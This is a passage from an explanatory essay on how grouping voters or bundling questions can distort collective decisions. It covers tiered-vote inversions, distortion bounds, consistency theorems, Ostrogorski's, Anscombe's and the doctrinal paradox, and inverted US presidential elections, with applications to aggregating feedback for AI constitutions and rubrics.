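The bias comes from the tie rule. If each group of four settled ties with a fair coin, it would have the same chance of choosing the challenger as a group of three, and the threshold would return to 50%. Larger groups also reduce the bias because they tie less often. With the original tie rule, the threshold is 100% for groups of two, because one supporter is enough to keep the incumbent in place. It is about 65% for groups of six and continues to fall towards 50% for larger even-sized groups.

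Nobody chose the 77% threshold here. It follows from a reasonable-looking local rule and the decision to use groups of four. Some people would defend a bias towards the status quo, for example because change is disruptive, but a constitution that required a 77% majority would make that number explicit, so everyone could argue about it.

### How easily a few changed votes flip the result

Misread questions, wrong clicks and cheating can all change votes. In a large electorate, a few such changes are unlikely to flip a direct vote, but tiers make the result more fragile. *Designing Stable Elections* (Heilman, 2021) surveys results on elections in which each cast vote has a small, independent chance of changing. If people vote by coin toss and belong to 51 equal states, these changes are about 5.7 times as likely to flip a two-tier result as a direct one. In simulations with state populations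 from the 2010 US census, the ratio was more than four.

If one vote in 100,000 changes, Heilman's formulas give a 0.2% chance of flipping the direct result and about a 1.1% chance of flipping the two-tier one. The two-tier result flips more often because it depends on 51 separate state counts instead of one, and an error in a nearly tied state can reverse that state's whole contribution. The ratio of the two chances is √(2 × 51/π), or about 5.7, so it grows with the square root of the number of groups.

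Elchanan Mossel, Ryan O'Donnell and Krzysztof Oleszkiewicz proved that, in large electorates, majority voting withstands random vote changes best among rules that give both options an equal chance and every voter only a small influence. These conditions exclude rules that are stable because, for example, they always elect the same candidate or obey one voter. Direct majority voting also gives an adversary who can change a fixed number of votes the fewest opportunities to reverse the result.

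Real voters don't toss coins, and Heilman calls the assumption unrealistic, but tiered results can be fragile in real elections too. In the 1976 US presidential election, the winner led by about 1.7 million votes nationally. An adversary would have had to switch about 850,000 votes to reverse the popular result, but switching 12,791 votes in Ohio and Mississippi would have changed the outcome in the Electoral College.

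### When grouping improves accuracy

The proof in favour of direct voting assumes that voters are independent and equally reliable. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in a working paper also titled *Jury Theorems*, argue that independence and competence are in fundamental tension. One reason is that people often become competent by learning from the same evidence, and if that evidence is misleading, they make the same mistake.

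Kao and Couzin studied this problem in a model of animal groups, such as schools of fish. Each animal follows either its own independent cue or a cue shared by the whole group. In one example, an animal follows its own cue 60% of the time, and that cue is right 65% of the time. The shared cue is right half the time. When it is wrong, each animal has only a 39% chance of choosing correctly, so the majority in a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

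Larger groups can therefore do worse. In this example, one animal is right 59% of the time, a group of five 62%, and a group of 51 only about 53%. Splitting a large group into subgroups helps because it discards information, some of it misleading. Across many settings with a shared cue, splitting a group of N into about √N equal subgroups often gave the highest accuracy, although that number of subgroups gives the lowest accuracy when voters are independent.

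But the improvement can be small. In the same example, 49 animals in seven groups of seven are right about 55% of the time, compared with 53% for a direct vote. The best arrangement that Kao and Couzin found for 51 animals gave six animals one vote each and the other 45 a single vote as a group. That raises accuracy to about 58%, but it allows four individuals to overrule the other 47. Asking five animals at random would be more accurate and much simpler.

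Tiers can help more when some groups are better informed and less likely to vote. *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* gives an example with three groups of five. In two groups, members are right with a high probability, but only three of the five vote. In the third, everyone votes, and members are wrong as often as the others are right. If that probability is 90%, the two-tier vote is correct 94.5% of the time and the direct vote only 68.5%. Well-informed voters outnumber misinformed ones by only six to five in the direct vote, but their groups have two of the three votes in the second tier.

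Low turnout explains only part of this advantage. If all 15 people voted, the tiers would still do better, at 98.3% to 95.4%, because the misinformed voters are all in one group and can't affect the other two. Concentrating voters in one group is also how the majority lost in the earlier example of three panels. Whether this helps or harms depends on whether the people in the isolated group are mistaken or simply want something different.

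Discussion is a separate reason to form groups. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, had a minute to agree on an answer in groups of five, then answered alone again. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's initial answers.

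This is good evidence that discussion helps, but weaker evidence that tiers do. The researchers averaged the groups' numerical answers, so no majority vote discarded a margin. Averaging people's revised individual answers instead gave more accurate results overall. The benefit also depended on talking, since second attempts at questions that the groups hadn't discussed reduced the error by less than 3%. An organiser could therefore let people talk in small groups and then count everyone individually.

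Adding more judges doesn't always help either, especially when they are AI models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels of three to seven judges assess debates between two AI systems. Weighted voting raised human judges' accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards, but no method of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy, even with larger panels.

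These are all gains in finding a correct answer, and they don't carry over neatly to preferences. If a shared experience leads most people to prefer A, no independent fact justifies discounting their votes. Discussion may change what people want, but there is no correct answer, like the height of a tower, to check the new preferences against. Discussion can even make inversions more likely if the groups drift apart, as they did in Buenos Aires, where it narrowed the differences within groups and widened those between them. The turnout argument carries over best, because a tiered vote can sometimes match what all eligible people want better than a count of those who took part.

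Feedback on AI systems mixes questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a program runs, with questions that are largely a matter of taste, such as whether a reply is too blunt. An annotator who only marks which reply is better may have considered both kinds, and the label doesn't show which kind decided the choice.

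## Choices among more than two options

When people choose among three or more options, no option may be the favourite of more than half of them, so there may be no direct majority to compare with the groups' decision. Some researchers instead measure how much people lose when the groups choose badly, taking into account how strongly people feel about the options. Others ask whether a voting rule gives the same result however people are grouped.

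### How much the groups can lose

Filos-Ratsikas, Micha and Voudouris (2019), in *The distortion of distributed voting*, assume that each person has one unit of value to divide among the options. Someone who cares only about option a gives it the whole unit, and someone indifferent among four options gives each 0.25. An option's welfare is the sum of the values people give it. Each group picks a winner with the same voting rule, and the option that wins the most groups, or the groups with the most weight, wins overall. Then

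distributed distortion = the largest possible value of (welfare of the best option / welfare of the winning option)

for a given voting rule, number of options and number of groups. A distortion of 1 means that the best option always wins. A distortion of 5 means that the winner can have as little as a fifth of the best option's welfare.

In the paper's example, seven people in groups of 3, 2 and 2 choose among three options, and each group's weight equals its size.

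| Person | Group | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 3.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Suppose each group uses range voting, adding up its members' exact values and picking the option with the highest total. Group 1 picks c over a by 1.2 to 1.1, group 2 picks a, and group 3 picks b. Group 1 has the most weight, so c wins overall, although c has the lowest welfare of the three. The best option, a, has about 2.8 times as much (3.9/1.4). Range voting in a single pool would have chosen a.

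Plurality voting produces the same three group winners, so c wins again. In a single pool, b would have won under plurality with three of the seven votes, and the ratio would have been about 2.3. Plurality does badly here even without groups because it counts only first choices, and a is everyone's first or second choice.

For k groups of equal size and weight choosing among m options, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that the distributed distortion is

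1 + mk/2 under range voting

1 + 3m²k/4 under plurality

Their argument also gives 1 + m²/2 for plurality in a single pool. With four options, the worst cases are:

| Voting rule | One pool | Three equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Range voting | 1 | 7 |
| Plurality | 9 | 37 |

The 7 comes from an example with three groups of 100 people and four options, a, b, c and d. Each person in group 1 gives about 0.25 to every option, but slightly more to a than to the others. Each person in group 2 gives the whole unit to b. Each person in group 3 gives slightly more than half to c and the rest to b. The groups pick a, b and c respectively, and the tie goes to a, which has a welfare of about 25. Option b has about 25 + 100 + 50 = 175, which is 7 times as much.

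The loss grows with k because an option may win overall by winning only one group, while a better option can add welfare in every group. A fourth group like group 3, with its own local favourite, would add 50 to b's welfare and nothing to a's. Plurality increases the loss further because a group's winner may be the favourite of only one member in m, and those members may prefer it only slightly.

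The example works without the tie. If group 2 resembled group 3 but slightly preferred d to b, b would win no group, but its welfare would still be five times a's. *Revisiting the Distortion of Distributed Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris, 2023) shows that no other deterministic way of choosing among the group winners makes the distortion grow more slowly with k and m. An organiser who sees only three different names can't tell which one came from the almost indifferent group.

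The proofs that these bounds can be reached use more options than groups, so that every group can have a different winner. If there are at least as many groups as options, the overall winner must carry at least k/m groups. The same reasoning then limits the ratio to 1 + m²/2 under range voting and 1 + 3m³/4 under plurality, however many groups there are. For two options, these limits are 3 and 7. The limit of 7 corresponds to the familiar case in which just over a quarter of the people outvote the rest, if that quarter barely prefers its option and the rest care only about theirs.

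This protection disappears when the groups differ in size. If one group has a single member, the other has everyone else, and both have the same weight, the ratio can reach 1 + m(n − 1), where n is the number of people.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues tested less extreme preferences using Jester, a dataset in which about 70,000 people rated jokes. In each of 1,000 simulations, they drew 100 people who had rated the eight most-rated jokes and divided them into groups. When they divided people at random, grouping increased distortion only slightly. Plurality's average distortion was 3.7% higher with five groups than with a single pool, and 6.4% higher with 25 groups.

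They then tried 100 random divisions of each sample and kept the most harmful one. The average ratio rose to between about 4.5 and 5.5 under all four voting rules they tested, compared with 1 to 1.05 in a single pool. More groups didn't always make things worse. With equal weights, two groups did more damage than five. Because the samples reflected real people's tastes, the results show that serious losses can occur without contrived preferences if someone can choose a bad enough division.

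### When people prefer the closest option

In a different model, people and options are points in a space, and an option's cost to a person is the distance between them. The space might be a map or a range of political views. Distances obey the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. People rank the options from nearest to farthest, and the organiser sees only the rankings. Distortion is now the worst-case ratio of the winner's cost to the lowest possible cost.

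In a single pool, the best deterministic voting rules have a distortion of 3, and none can do better. Suppose options A and B are one unit apart. Half the people are midway between them and narrowly prefer A, while the other half are at B. The rankings are evenly split, so a rule might pick A. The average distance to A is 0.75, three times the average distance of 0.25 to B. A rule that picked B would have the same distortion in the mirror image of this case.

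Two tiers of majority voting can do worse than a single majority vote. Option A can win with the votes of just over a quarter of the people, even if those people are all midway between A and B and everyone else is at B. If the distance between A and B is 1, the average distance is about 7/8 to A and 1/8 to B, a ratio of about 7.

Abam, Kareshki and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Bounds On the Distortion of Randomized and Deterministic Distributed Voting*, study what the best possible two-tier procedures can guarantee. They consider four ways to measure cost and allow a lottery either in the second stage only or in both stages. A range in the table means the best achievable figure is still unknown.

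| Cost to minimise | No lottery | Lottery in second stage | Lottery in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the groups' average costs | 7 to 11 | 5 − 2/k | about 3 |
| Average of the cost to each group's worst-off member | 4.2 to 7 | 3 | about 3 |
| Average cost in the worst-off group | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Cost to the worst-off person | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When the groups are the same size, the first measure equals the average cost to everyone, so it is the one to compare with the single-pool figure of 3. On that measure, using two deterministic tiers at least doubles the worst case.

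The bound of 5 − 2/k equals 3 for one group and 4.33 for three, and approaches 5 as the number of groups grows. A simple example produces the three-group figure. A and B are again one unit apart, and there are three groups of 100 people. In group 1, 50 people stand midway and choose A, while the other 50 stand at B and choose B, and the tie goes to A. Everyone in the other two groups stands at B. The total distance is 25 to B and 275 to A. If the organiser picks one group's winner at random, A wins a third of the time, so the expected total distance is (275 + 25 + 25)/3, or about 108, which is 4.33 times the total for B.

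Suppose the organiser instead draws a random person in each group, takes that person's favourite, and picks one of the three results at random. A now wins a sixth of the time, and the ratio falls to 2.67. When the groups are of equal size, this is the same as drawing one person from the whole population, so the grouping has no effect. Abam and colleagues show that the procedure's ratio never exceeds 3 − 2/n for n people in groups of equal size, and that no other two-tier lottery can guarantee a lower ratio.

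A lottery in a single pool can do slightly better. Abam and colleagues cite a rule with a distortion of at most 2.753, so two tiers still add a little distortion in large groups. These figures are averages over many draws, and any one draw can choose an option that very few people want. In the model where people divide a unit of value, Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris likewise find lotteries over rankings whose distortion doesn't depend on the number of groups.

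Unlike in the model with units of value, the deterministic bounds here don't grow with k, because the second stage has more information. It treats each group's winner as a voter at that option's position who ranks all the options by distance. If most groups choose different options that are all close to B, this stage can pick B even though B won no group, which an organiser who receives only a list of names can't do.

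Distortion grows with k again when people want the chosen option to be far away. *Metric Distortion of Obnoxious Distributed Voting* (Voudouris, 2024) gives the example of choosing a site for a factory. Suppose three equal towns must choose among three sites, each one unit from the others. Towns 1 and 2 are next to site C, and each proposes a different site, A or B. Town 3 is about half a unit from every site and proposes C because it is very slightly farther away. If the three-way tie goes to C, two towns get a factory next door because they split their votes between A and B. With one resident in each town, the total distance is 0.5 for C and 2.5 for A, a ratio of 5.

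In general, Voudouris finds a worst-case ratio of 2 × min(m, k) − 1 when groups know the exact distances, where min(m, k) is the smaller of m and k. When groups know only the rankings, the ratio is 4 × min(m, k) − 1. With a single pool, the corresponding ratios are 1 for exact distances and 3 for rankings alone.

### Winning overall while losing every group

The option with the highest welfare can lose in every group, no matter how people are divided into groups of a given size. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues describe a family of such cases, including one with six people and four options. Two people give 0.68 to option p, two to q, and two to r. All six give their remaining 0.32 to s. Option s has the highest total welfare, 1.92 compared with 1.36 for each of the others. But in any pair of people, s gets 0.64 and some other option gets at least 0.68, so s never wins a pair.

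Here, s loses to different rivals in different pairs. Under some voting rules, including instant-runoff voting, the same option can even win every group and still lose when everyone votes together. This is called the multiple-district paradox. In the example below, two groups of 13 people rank three options.

| Ranking | Group 1 | Group 2 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 6 | 9 |
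| C, A, B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 5 | 0 | 5 |

In group 1, B has the fewest first choices and drops out, and A beats C by 8 to 5. In group 2, C drops out and A beats B by 7 to 6, so A wins both groups. When all 26 people vote together, C drops out with eight first choices, and B beats A by 14 to 12. The result changes because the five people in group 1 who ranked C first preferred B to A. Their own group's count never used that preference because B had already dropped out.

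H. Peyton Young proved in 1975 that scoring rules, including those that break ties with further scoring rules, are the only rules that avoid this problem. The theorem covers rules that accept strict rankings from any finite number of people, treat all people alike and all options alike, and may declare ties. It requires such a rule to be consistent, meaning that whenever two separate groups have at least one winner in common, the winners in the combined group are exactly the ones they share.

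A scoring rule gives each option a fixed number of points for its position in each ranking and adds them up. Plurality gives one point for first place and none for the rest. With m options, the Borda count gives m − 1 points for first place, m − 2 for second, and so on down to zero. Instant-runoff voting is not a scoring rule, and neither is any rule that always elects the option that beats every rival head to head when one exists.

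Consistency does not apply when groups disagree. Plurality satisfies it, but the inversion still occurred in the earlier example, where the three panels chose A, A and B.

Dindar, Laffond and Laine (2017), in *The strong referendum paradox*, study indirect elections in which people rank finitely many options, with ties allowed. Each group combines its members' rankings into one group ranking, and a voting rule picks one or more winners from the group rankings. The strong paradox occurs when the direct and indirect results differ for every possible distribution of people across the groups. Dindar and colleagues prove that all indirect elections based on a scoring rule are exposed to it. For some sets of preferences, then, redrawing the group boundaries can't restore the direct result, even though scoring rules are the ones that pass Young's test.

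### When the grouping makes no difference

*Consistent representative democracy* (Chambers, 2008) examines whether a different voting rule could satisfy representative consistency, which requires the two-stage result to equal the direct result for every set of votes and every division into groups. Each person votes for one option from a finite list, and the rule must return a single winner for any finite number of voters. The same rule applies at both stages, and a group's winner counts as many times as the group has members.

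Chambers adds two mild conditions. Unanimity means that an option wins if everyone votes for it, and anonymity means that it doesn't matter who cast which vote. With an unlimited supply of potential voters, the only rules that meet all three conditions are those Chambers calls partial priority rules. Such a rule assigns every pair of options a fallback, which may be one of the two or a third option. Combining options in any order must give the same fallback. The winner is the combined fallback of all the options that received any votes.

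One such rule keeps a company's current policy unless everyone votes for the same change. If some people vote for change X and others for change Y, the current policy stays, whether Y gets one vote or a million. With two options, one is the default and wins unless every voter chooses the other. Majority rule fails because it depends on vote counts, which are lost when each group passes on only its winner.

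Bervoets and Merlin (2011), in *Gerrymander-proof representative democracies*, reach a similar conclusion without requiring the same rule at both stages. They assume a finite list of candidates, a fixed number of voters (at least three), and a fixed number of groups (at least two, but fewer than the number of voters). No group is empty, and each may have its own rule, which depends only on its members' votes. The second stage uses only the list of group winners, not the groups' sizes. A procedure is gerrymander-proof if moving voters between groups never changes the result.

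Suppose a candidate who gets every vote in a group must win that group. Bervoets and Merlin prove that a gerrymander-proof procedure must then either always elect the same candidate or make every voter pivotal. A voter is pivotal if, in at least one case where everyone votes for the same candidate, that voter could change the result by voting differently. With two candidates, the only procedures left either always elect the same candidate or give one result when everyone votes for a particular candidate and the opposite result otherwise.

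Bervoets and Merlin also try a weaker condition, which requires only that a group of one person choose what that person voted for. With two candidates, this adds just one family of rules, in which the winner depends on whether the number of votes for one candidate is odd or even. Under these rules, changing any single vote changes the result, which does not make the procedure more attractive.

These theorems impose a strong condition because they allow any division into groups. If three people vote for A and two for B, an organiser can put the three A voters in one group and each B voter in a separate group, so that B wins two groups to one. Requiring groups of equal size would prevent this. Bervoets and Merlin report that their two-candidate result still holds for groups of exactly two, but their proofs don't extend to larger equal groups without further assumptions. They also cite earlier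 work by Gilbert Laffond and Jean Lainé, who found conflicts between direct and indirect majority decisions with equal groups and at least three options.

Having groups report a full ranking instead of a winner isn't enough to avoid the problem, as Mori (2026) shows in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*. In Mori's model, people may rank the options with ties, and each group's ranking counts once for every member. Mori requires representative consistency, anonymity, equal treatment of the options, and weak Pareto, which means that if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the final ranking. With at least four options and a countably infinite supply of potential voters, no rule meets all four conditions. With two options, the only rule that meets them returns a tie unless everyone agrees.

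Layered aggregation can change the result of a Borda count. Suppose one person prefers x to everything else, a second is indifferent among all the options, and a third prefers y to everything else. In a direct count, x and y tie. If the first two people form a group, their combined ranking puts x first because the indifferent person has no objection. Counting that ranking twice, once for each member, treats the indifferent person as a full supporter of x, so x wins.

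Reporting strength of preference doesn't solve this either if the organiser rescales each group's report as though it came from one person. Mori proves that the same four conditions also conflict for preferences over gambles, which reveal how strongly a person prefers one option to another relative to a third. Three options are enough to produce this conflict. Relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's values to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up, fails in the same way as the Borda count. A group with one enthusiast and one indifferent member has a weaker total preference than a group of two enthusiasts, but rescaling makes the two groups' preferences look equally strong.

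All these results apply only when a group's report has the same form as one person's ballot. A tally or a sum of scores doesn't have that form, so a procedure that passes totals up unchanged and picks a winner only at the end can avoid the problem. *An axiomatic theory of political representation* describes a related solution, in which the result itself can be a proportion. For two options, a rule that satisfies the paper's three conditions must either ignore the proportions of votes or give a different result for every proportion. Dividing a budget according to vote shares does the latter. With the three panels, A would get 51% of the first two panels' money and 10% of the third's, or 37% of the total, the same share as in a direct vote.

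## Decisions that bundle several questions

A constitution for an AI model has many provisions, and a scoring rubric has many criteria. People may accept some and reject others, so an organiser has to combine answers to different questions as well as answers from different people. The organiser can count the votes on each provision separately and adopt the winning answers, or ask people to choose between complete packages. These two methods can give opposite results even when everyone votes in a single pool.

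### Ostrogorski's paradox

*Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives an example with five voters and three issues, relabelled here as provisions of a constitution. Each voter considers the provisions equally important and prefers the package that matches more of their answers.

| Person | Provision 1 | Provision 2 | Provision 3 | Preferred package |
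|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | All no |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | All no |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | All no |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | All yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | All yes |
| Majority | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | All no, 3–2 |

Most people prefer the all-no package, which takes the minority position on every provision. This is Ostrogorski's paradox, after Moisey Ostrogorski, who wrote a critical study of political parties in 1902. Grandi (2014), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, credits Rae and Daudt with naming it in 1976. In their version, which Nurmi (1997) reproduces in *Referendum Design*, one party wins 60% of the vote although 60% of voters side with its rival on each issue.

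The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier inversion, where six votes beat nine, except that each group of three voters is now one person's three answers. *Two-stage discrete aggregation* (Nermuth, 1992) uses Ostrogorski's paradox as the starting point for an impossibility theorem about populations divided into subgroups.

Voting on amendments doesn't produce a stable result. Suppose the group starts with the all-no package and votes on changing one provision at a time. Each change to yes passes 3–2, so after three votes the group has the all-yes package. But a proposal to return to the all-no package would then also pass 3–2.

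Every package in this example loses to another. Baharav and colleagues show that if everyone gives the provisions the same weights, only a package of majority answers can avoid this, because any other package loses to one that switches a provision to the majority's answer. Checking whether a package of majority answers is unbeaten is co-NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works for every large table. With 20 provisions, though, there are only about a million packages, and a computer can check them all.

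### Anscombe's paradox

If the organiser adopts the majority answer on each provision anyway, persons 1, 2 and 3 each lose on two of the three provisions. Most people therefore lose on most issues, even though a majority decided each one. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) credits this paradox to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe.

The table shows both paradoxes, but they can occur separately. If we add two provisions that all five people support, persons 1, 2 and 3 agree with the all-yes package on three provisions out of five. Anscombe's paradox then disappears, and everyone would approve the package in a yes-or-no vote. But the package would lose 3–2 to one that keeps the two unanimous provisions and reverses the other three, which Baharav and colleagues also count as Ostrogorski's paradox. A developer who only asked the public to approve or reject a draft constitution could therefore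 get unanimous approval and never discover an alternative that most people prefer.

A small compromise can sometimes win majority support. In the original table, changing provision 3 to no raises the number of people who agree with most of the package from two to four, but it overrules a 3–2 majority on that provision. Baharav and colleagues prove that when everyone weighs the provisions the same way, some package always has at least as many supporters as opponents and matches the majority answers on provisions carrying more than half of the total weight. The guarantee fails when people weigh the provisions differently. Even with two different sets of weights, every package with enough support may be very far from the majority answers.

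Weights can also make the paradox disappear. If persons 1, 2 and 3 each care more about the one provision they support than about the other two combined, all five people prefer the all-yes package. Their yes-or-no answers haven't changed, so a questionnaire that doesn't measure how much each provision matters to people can't show whether most of them are satisfied or frustrated.

### The doctrinal paradox

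The questions in a rubric may also be logically connected. In a hypothetical example, a rubric tells a model to refuse a request if and only if the request could lead to serious harm and the answer would add materially to what people can easily find elsewhere. Three reviewers judge one request.

| Reviewer | Could lead to serious harm? | Would the answer add materially? | Refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
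| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

Each condition has majority support, but only one reviewer accepts both. This is the doctrinal paradox, or discursive dilemma, which comes from Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 research on American courts. In Grandi's version, most judges find that the contract was valid and most find that the defendant broke it, but most also conclude that the defendant isn't liable.

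What the model learns depends on what the panel reports. If the panel reports its majority answers on the two conditions, which are the premises, the developer applies the rubric and trains the model to refuse. If it reports only its majority conclusion, the developer trains the model to answer. The developer can't work out the majority conclusion from the tallies for the two conditions, because the same pair of 2–1 votes would result if the same two reviewers had accepted both conditions, in which case most reviewers would want a refusal.

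With this rubric, voting on premises can only add refusals. If a majority accepts both conditions, each condition has a majority, but each can have a majority without most reviewers accepting both. If the rubric instead required refusal when either condition held, voting on premises could only remove refusals. The conflict can get worse with more conditions. Suppose a refusal requires five conditions and a different fifth of the reviewers rejects each one. Every condition then has 80% support, so voting on premises produces a refusal that no reviewer wants.

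If the conditions are matters of fact, the more accurate method depends on the case. Suppose each of three reviewers judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. When both conditions hold, voting on premises correctly produces a refusal about 80% of the time, compared with 70% for voting on conclusions. When only one holds, voting on premises wrongly produces a refusal 9% of the time, compared with 7%. A developer who worries more about harmful answers than needless refusals has a reason to have reviewers vote on premises.

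Replacing majority rule doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) explains that the paradox illustrates a more general impossibility for groups that decide several connected questions. This result is related but not identical to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about collective choices among three or more options.

### Party lists that leave every voter worse off

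Grouping both people and questions can make the result worse for everyone. Dindar, Laffond and Lainé prove this for party-list elections in *Referendum Paradox for Party-List Proportional Representation* (2020). In their model, voters have yes-or-no views on several independent issues and judge a set of positions by how many they disagree with. Each party's platform takes the majority view of its supporters on each issue. Parties get seats in proportion to their votes, and parliament decides each issue by majority. With enough voters and issues, every voter can prefer the outcome of direct votes on the issues to parliament's decisions.

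In a constructed example of this, five parties have three voters each, and every voter supports three of five proposals and opposes the other two.

| Party | Proposals opposed by each of its three voters | Proposals the party opposes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2; 1 and 3; 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 2 and 3; 2 and 4; 3 and 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | 3 and 4; 3 and 5; 4 and 5 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 4 | 4 and 5; 4 and 1; 5 and 1 | 4, 5, 1 |
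| 5 | 5 and 1; 5 and 2; 1 and 2 | 5, 1, 2 |

Three of the five parties oppose each proposal, so parliament rejects all five, and every voter agrees with two of the results. In a direct vote, each proposal would pass nine to six, and every voter would agree with three of the results. No voter's views are closer to another party's platform than to their own party's. The arithmetic would be the same if five equal panels each drafted a constitution by majority vote and a company kept only the provisions that appeared in most of the drafts.

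Forming better parties doesn't necessarily prevent the paradox. *Party-list Proportional Representation (PLPR) in Partisan Politics*, a poster by the same researchers, reports that it can occur even when no group of a party's supporters could move together to another party and get a platform closer to their views, or a final outcome they all prefer. The paradox can't occur if there is only one party, or if every distinct set of views has its own party. With two parties, it occurs only if ties are broken in a particular way.

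The result also depends on voters judging each package only by the number of issues on which they disagree with it. If they do, no other package can be better for everyone than the direct outcome, because majority answers minimise the total number of disagreements. This may not hold when people's views on one issue depend on another. For example, some people might accept either of two safety restrictions but find the combination unbearable.

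### Do these cases share one cause?

In *The Sum of the Parts Can Violate the Whole* (2001), Saari and Sieberg explain that voting on questions separately can give a different result from voting on them as a bundle because separate totals lose information. The totals show how many people said yes to each question, but not which answers came from the same person. Saari and Sieberg use geometry to find every set of ballots that could produce given totals and to calculate how likely different patterns are.

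This is why the totals in the five-person table don't determine which package most people prefer. Suppose three people said yes to everything and two said no to everything. Every provision would still pass 3–2, but most people would prefer the all-yes package. There are 1,000 ways to fill in the table with exactly two no votes on each provision, and the all-no package wins in 60 of them. If all 1,000 were equally likely, Ostrogorski's paradox would occur 6% of the time.

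However, the missing links don't show which result is better. A vote on packages also discards information, because it treats the 2–1 preferences of persons 1, 2 and 3 the same as the 3–0 preferences of persons 4 and 5.

The doctrinal paradox fits the explanation well, since the totals for each condition don't show how many reviewers accept both. But losing the links between answers isn't always harmful. Suppose each person's answers obey some logical rule. Grandi proves that, with an odd number of people, the majority answers are guaranteed to obey the rule if and only if it can be broken down into requirements that each involve at most two answers.

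For example, suppose nobody thinks a model should both refuse a request and answer it in full. If one majority voted to refuse and another voted to answer in full, at least one person would have voted for both, which contradicts the assumption. But three majorities may have no member in common. The refusal rubric connects three answers (the two conditions and the conclusion), so the majority answers can be inconsistent even when each person's answers are consistent.

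Pigozzi (2005), in *Two aggregation paradoxes in social decision making*, points out another difference between the doctrinal paradox and Ostrogorski's paradox. The majority answers contradict one another in the first, while in the second both packages are consistent but the winner depends on whether people vote on single issues or whole packages. Pigozzi still considers the structures similar enough to use the same procedure for both, and proposes a method from AI research for merging sets of beliefs.

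The lost links between a voter's answers on different issues explain the party-list result less well. Parliament and a direct vote both decide one issue at a time, so neither uses those links. If parties reported how many of their supporters favored each side of each issue, parliament could add up the counts and get the same result as a direct vote. The missing information is the margin within each party, as in inversions on a single question. The links matter for how voters sort themselves into parties and for whether each voter is worse off overall, but correcting the result doesn't require restoring them.

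### When bundling is harmless

Bundling is safer when the majorities on each provision are large, which an organiser can check from the totals alone. In Anscombe's paradox, more than half of the people are in the minority on more than half of the provisions, so minority answers make up more than a quarter of all answers. The paradox is therefore impossible if the majorities average at least 75%. Carl Wagner published this result in 1983 as the rule of three-fourths.

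Baharav and colleagues show that when everyone uses the same weights, ruling out Ostrogorski's paradox requires a majority of at least 75% on every provision. An average above 75% isn't enough. In the earlier example with two unanimous provisions, the majorities averaged 76%, but the all-yes package still lost to an alternative.

Ruling out the doctrinal paradox can require still larger majorities. If a refusal requires k conditions, support above 1 − 1/(2k) for each condition guarantees that most people accept them all. This threshold is 75% for two conditions and 95% for ten.

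Similar opinions can also prevent Anscombe's paradox. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) cites a proof by Laffond and Lainé that the paradox can't occur if every pair of people disagrees on less than about 41% of the issues.

Even narrow majorities are safe if people differ only in how far they would go. Suppose an odd number of people decide whether a model may discuss a drug's risks, its doses and its synthesis, and anyone who would allow one of these topics would also allow those before it. The majority answers then match the middle person's views, and no other package can beat them if everyone gives the topics equal weight. If a rival package removes at least as many permissions as it adds, the majority made up of the middle person and everyone more permissive likes it no better. If it adds more than it removes, the same is true of the majority made up of the middle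 person and everyone stricter.

This ordering also rules out the doctrinal paradox when a decision requires several conditions, because everyone who accepts the most demanding condition accepts the rest. Inversions between panels can still occur, since the middle position among the panels may differ from the middle position among all individuals. But the outcome can't be one that everyone likes less than the direct result, because the direct result is the middle person's ideal package.

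Laffond and Lainé identified a broader condition, called single-switch preferences, that rules out Ostrogorski's paradox. It holds if the organiser can reorder the questions, and reverse the wording of some, so that each person's yes answers all come at the beginning or all at the end. Baharav and colleagues give a fast way to check this from individual answers, and extend the guarantee to questions with different weights, as long as the weights are the same for everyone. They also find that if answers are random, the chance of meeting the condition approaches zero as the numbers of people and questions grow. Answers about graded limits on a single topic may well meet it, but answers about a constitution that covers privacy, humour and medical advice probably won't.

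## How often elections have been inverted, and why

Americans elect their president through the Electoral College, a two-tier system. Each state has two electors for its senators, plus one for each of its seats in the House of Representatives, which depend on population. With three more for Washington DC, the total is now 538. Almost every state gives all its electors to the candidate with the most votes there, whatever the margin.

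### Four inverted presidential elections

Since 1828, four candidates have won the popular vote and lost the presidency in the Electoral College.

| Year | Winner's electors | Loser's electors | Loser's share of the two-party vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1876 | Hayes, 185 | Tilden, 184 | 51.5% |
| 1888 | Harrison, 233 | Cleveland, 168 | 50.4% |
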